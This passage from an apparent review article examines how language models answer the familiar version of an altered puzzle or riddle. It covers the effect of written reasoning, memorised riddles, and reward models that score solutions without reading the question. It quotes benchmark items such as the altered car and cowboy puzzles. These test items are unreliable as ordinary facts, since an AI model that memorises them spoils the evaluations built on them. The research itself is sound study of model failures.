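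A test that includes only questions where the constraint applies would miss the cautious errors altogether. A model's average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2. One-sided accuracy differs from this by

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)],

so it is too generous whenever a model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. This was true of all ten models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 92% on the one-sided test but 80.5% on both versions together.

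The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs. The models tested were the versions available in July 2026, and several have since been replaced. They also had to choose between two options instead of giving advice freely.

The cautious errors could come from later training, since developers may reward models for noticing problems, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. They did find that asking models to be more careful works poorly. They tried three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, list the conditions for success or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. They also asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if the constraint nearly always applied, and its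 selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

Models that tended to miss the constraint did better when the prompt stated it, for instance by saying that a couch was far too heavy to carry. Across the scenarios, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 percentage points more often with a clause like this than with an irrelevant one, such as that the couch had a light grey cover. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to infer the constraint rather than from ignoring words in the prompt.

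### Answering the familiar problem

Famous puzzles can be used to test for remembered answers. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple problems in Chinese and changed a detail in each so that it needed a different solution. In one original problem, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they will meet. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

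Leading models of early 2025 scored much lower on the altered versions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. These figures don't measure how often the models repeated the original answer, since a wrong answer could also be a new mistake.

A model might reasonably treat an alteration as the user's typing error. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the altered problems rose to 26.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41.0% for o1. Correcting supposed errors may therefore explain some of o1's failures, but most remained.

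More recent models make similar mistakes with riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) edits the trick out of 30 riddles from the internet. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, counting the days is enough to explain it.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. The 100 people tested scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the edited versions, so the edited versions were not harder in themselves. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited versions, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

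A model can do well on altered wording and still miss an altered meaning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the form of competition mathematics problems and found that GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average. On the riddles, the same model's accuracy fell from 86% to 43% when the trick was removed. But the two abilities don't always trade off, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on the distorted problems and also did badly on the edited riddles.

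### Recall or a shortcut?

A model that has memorized a solution and one that uses a shortcut may both ignore the same edit, but they should behave differently on other inputs. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suggests that a memorized answer should survive small changes to a problem's meaning but may not survive a paraphrase. A shortcut should also apply to new problems that contain the cue. For example, a model that treats any question that sounds like a riddle as a trick question should make the same mistake on a newly written riddle.

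The riddle study found evidence that models recalled the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Two models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the original and 24% lower on the edited version.

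A general expectation of tricks would not by itself explain why models did worse on edited versions of riddles they remembered. Recall doesn't fully explain the errors either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each remembered 43% of the riddles, yet Claude got 35% of the edited versions right and Gemini got 86%. Evidently, a model can remember a riddle and still notice that it has changed. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly but still got about half of the edited versions wrong. It may have remembered solutions without the exact wording, since it closely paraphrased many riddles, or it may have relied on the riddles' style.

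The decisive test would be to write new riddles and edit out their tricks. A model that relies on recall should handle the edited versions well, while one that relies on the style of a riddle should handle them poorly.

Models do not always show signs of remembering a published puzzle. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used public logic puzzles with clues removed, so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. Models that remembered the original solution should have favoured it, but the rates at which three open-weight models chose it differed by less than one percentage point from a forecast based on solving procedures. However, the models may never have seen these puzzles in training, and they were smaller than those in the riddle study. The original solution also remained correct, so choosing it would not have been undersensitivity.

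### Does it help to reason first?

Hahn and Rofin's theory gives some reason to expect written reasoning to help, because a model can check a changed word in a separate step, but the results are mixed. The best comparisons use the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with several models of the time in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and simplified well-known puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

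| Model | Altered AIME, no reasoning | Altered AIME, reasoning | Altered puzzles, no reasoning | Altered puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Reasoning made the two Qwen models much worse and never clearly helped. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the solution to the usual version. In other cases, models dismissed the new condition as a typo.

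The models often registered the change at first. Jang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the altered condition. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, but only 38% of those attempts reached the right answer. With reasoning off, it passed in 84% of attempts, and 74% of those reached the right answer. This resembles Yoon and colleagues' finding that models processed the "not" in negated sentences but gave it too little weight.

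The researchers measured whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was more similar to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. When reasoning models ended up with a wrong answer, their reasoning had grown more similar to the original solution as it went on. Cutting the reasoning short therefore helped on the altered problems but not on the originals. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

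The other studies' results conflict on whether reasoning helps. Yan and colleagues found that it made little difference on their altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with reasoning and 26.8% without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found a large advantage for reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, got 59.7% right, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. Of the 51 puzzles that only one of them solved, o3 solved 48. But these are different models, so the gap may partly reflect other improvements in o3.

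Models can also learn shortcuts in how they reason. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on examples from two sources, one with reasoning that went straight to an answer and one with reasoning that went back to check the work. A model's reasoning style depended more on irrelevant words in the question than on the structure of the problem. Starting the reasoning with "Let" instead of "To" could also change its length and accuracy. If a changed problem is still worded like a routine one, such a model may skip the checking that would have revealed the change.

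This would be a habit learned in later training, and it suggests that the amount of reasoning matters less than whether the model returns to the question before answering. None of these comparisons covers the newest reasoning models, and the riddle study did not use extended reasoning with any of its nine models. The 2025 results are therefore better evidence of how reasoning can fail than of how often it fails now.

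### Grading solutions without the question

Later training often uses a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the first can learn to produce better ones. If the reward model ignored the question, training with it would give the first model little reason to read the question carefully. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate

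r(x, y) = P(solution y is correct | question x).

They found that removing the question changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. They also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions to each mathematics problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork models and eight for the Llama models. One Llama model learned to judge whole solutions and the other learned to judge individual steps.

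| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models still gave 71% to 93% of the improvement they gave with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models score a solution on whether it is consistent, not on whether it answers the question.

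That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that other deletion tests can mislead. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what is being calculated, so a careful marker could also find many errors without seeing the question. Showing the wrong question is a better test because it changes the correct score. Every candidate solution is now wrong, so a reward model that used the question should choose no better than chance. Three of the four models roughly matched chance. The smallest Skywork model still seemed to do better, but by only one percentage point.

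Randomly changing the numbers in the question also affected the scores more than removing the question did. These reward models therefore responded to obvious conflicts between question and solution. But replacing the whole question is a much cruder edit than changing cars driving towards each other to cars driving apart. One could test whether a reward model would encourage undersensitivity by showing it the altered car problem with the standard answer of 2.3 hours. The calculation is consistent and uses the right numbers, so only the direction of the cars shows that it is wrong.
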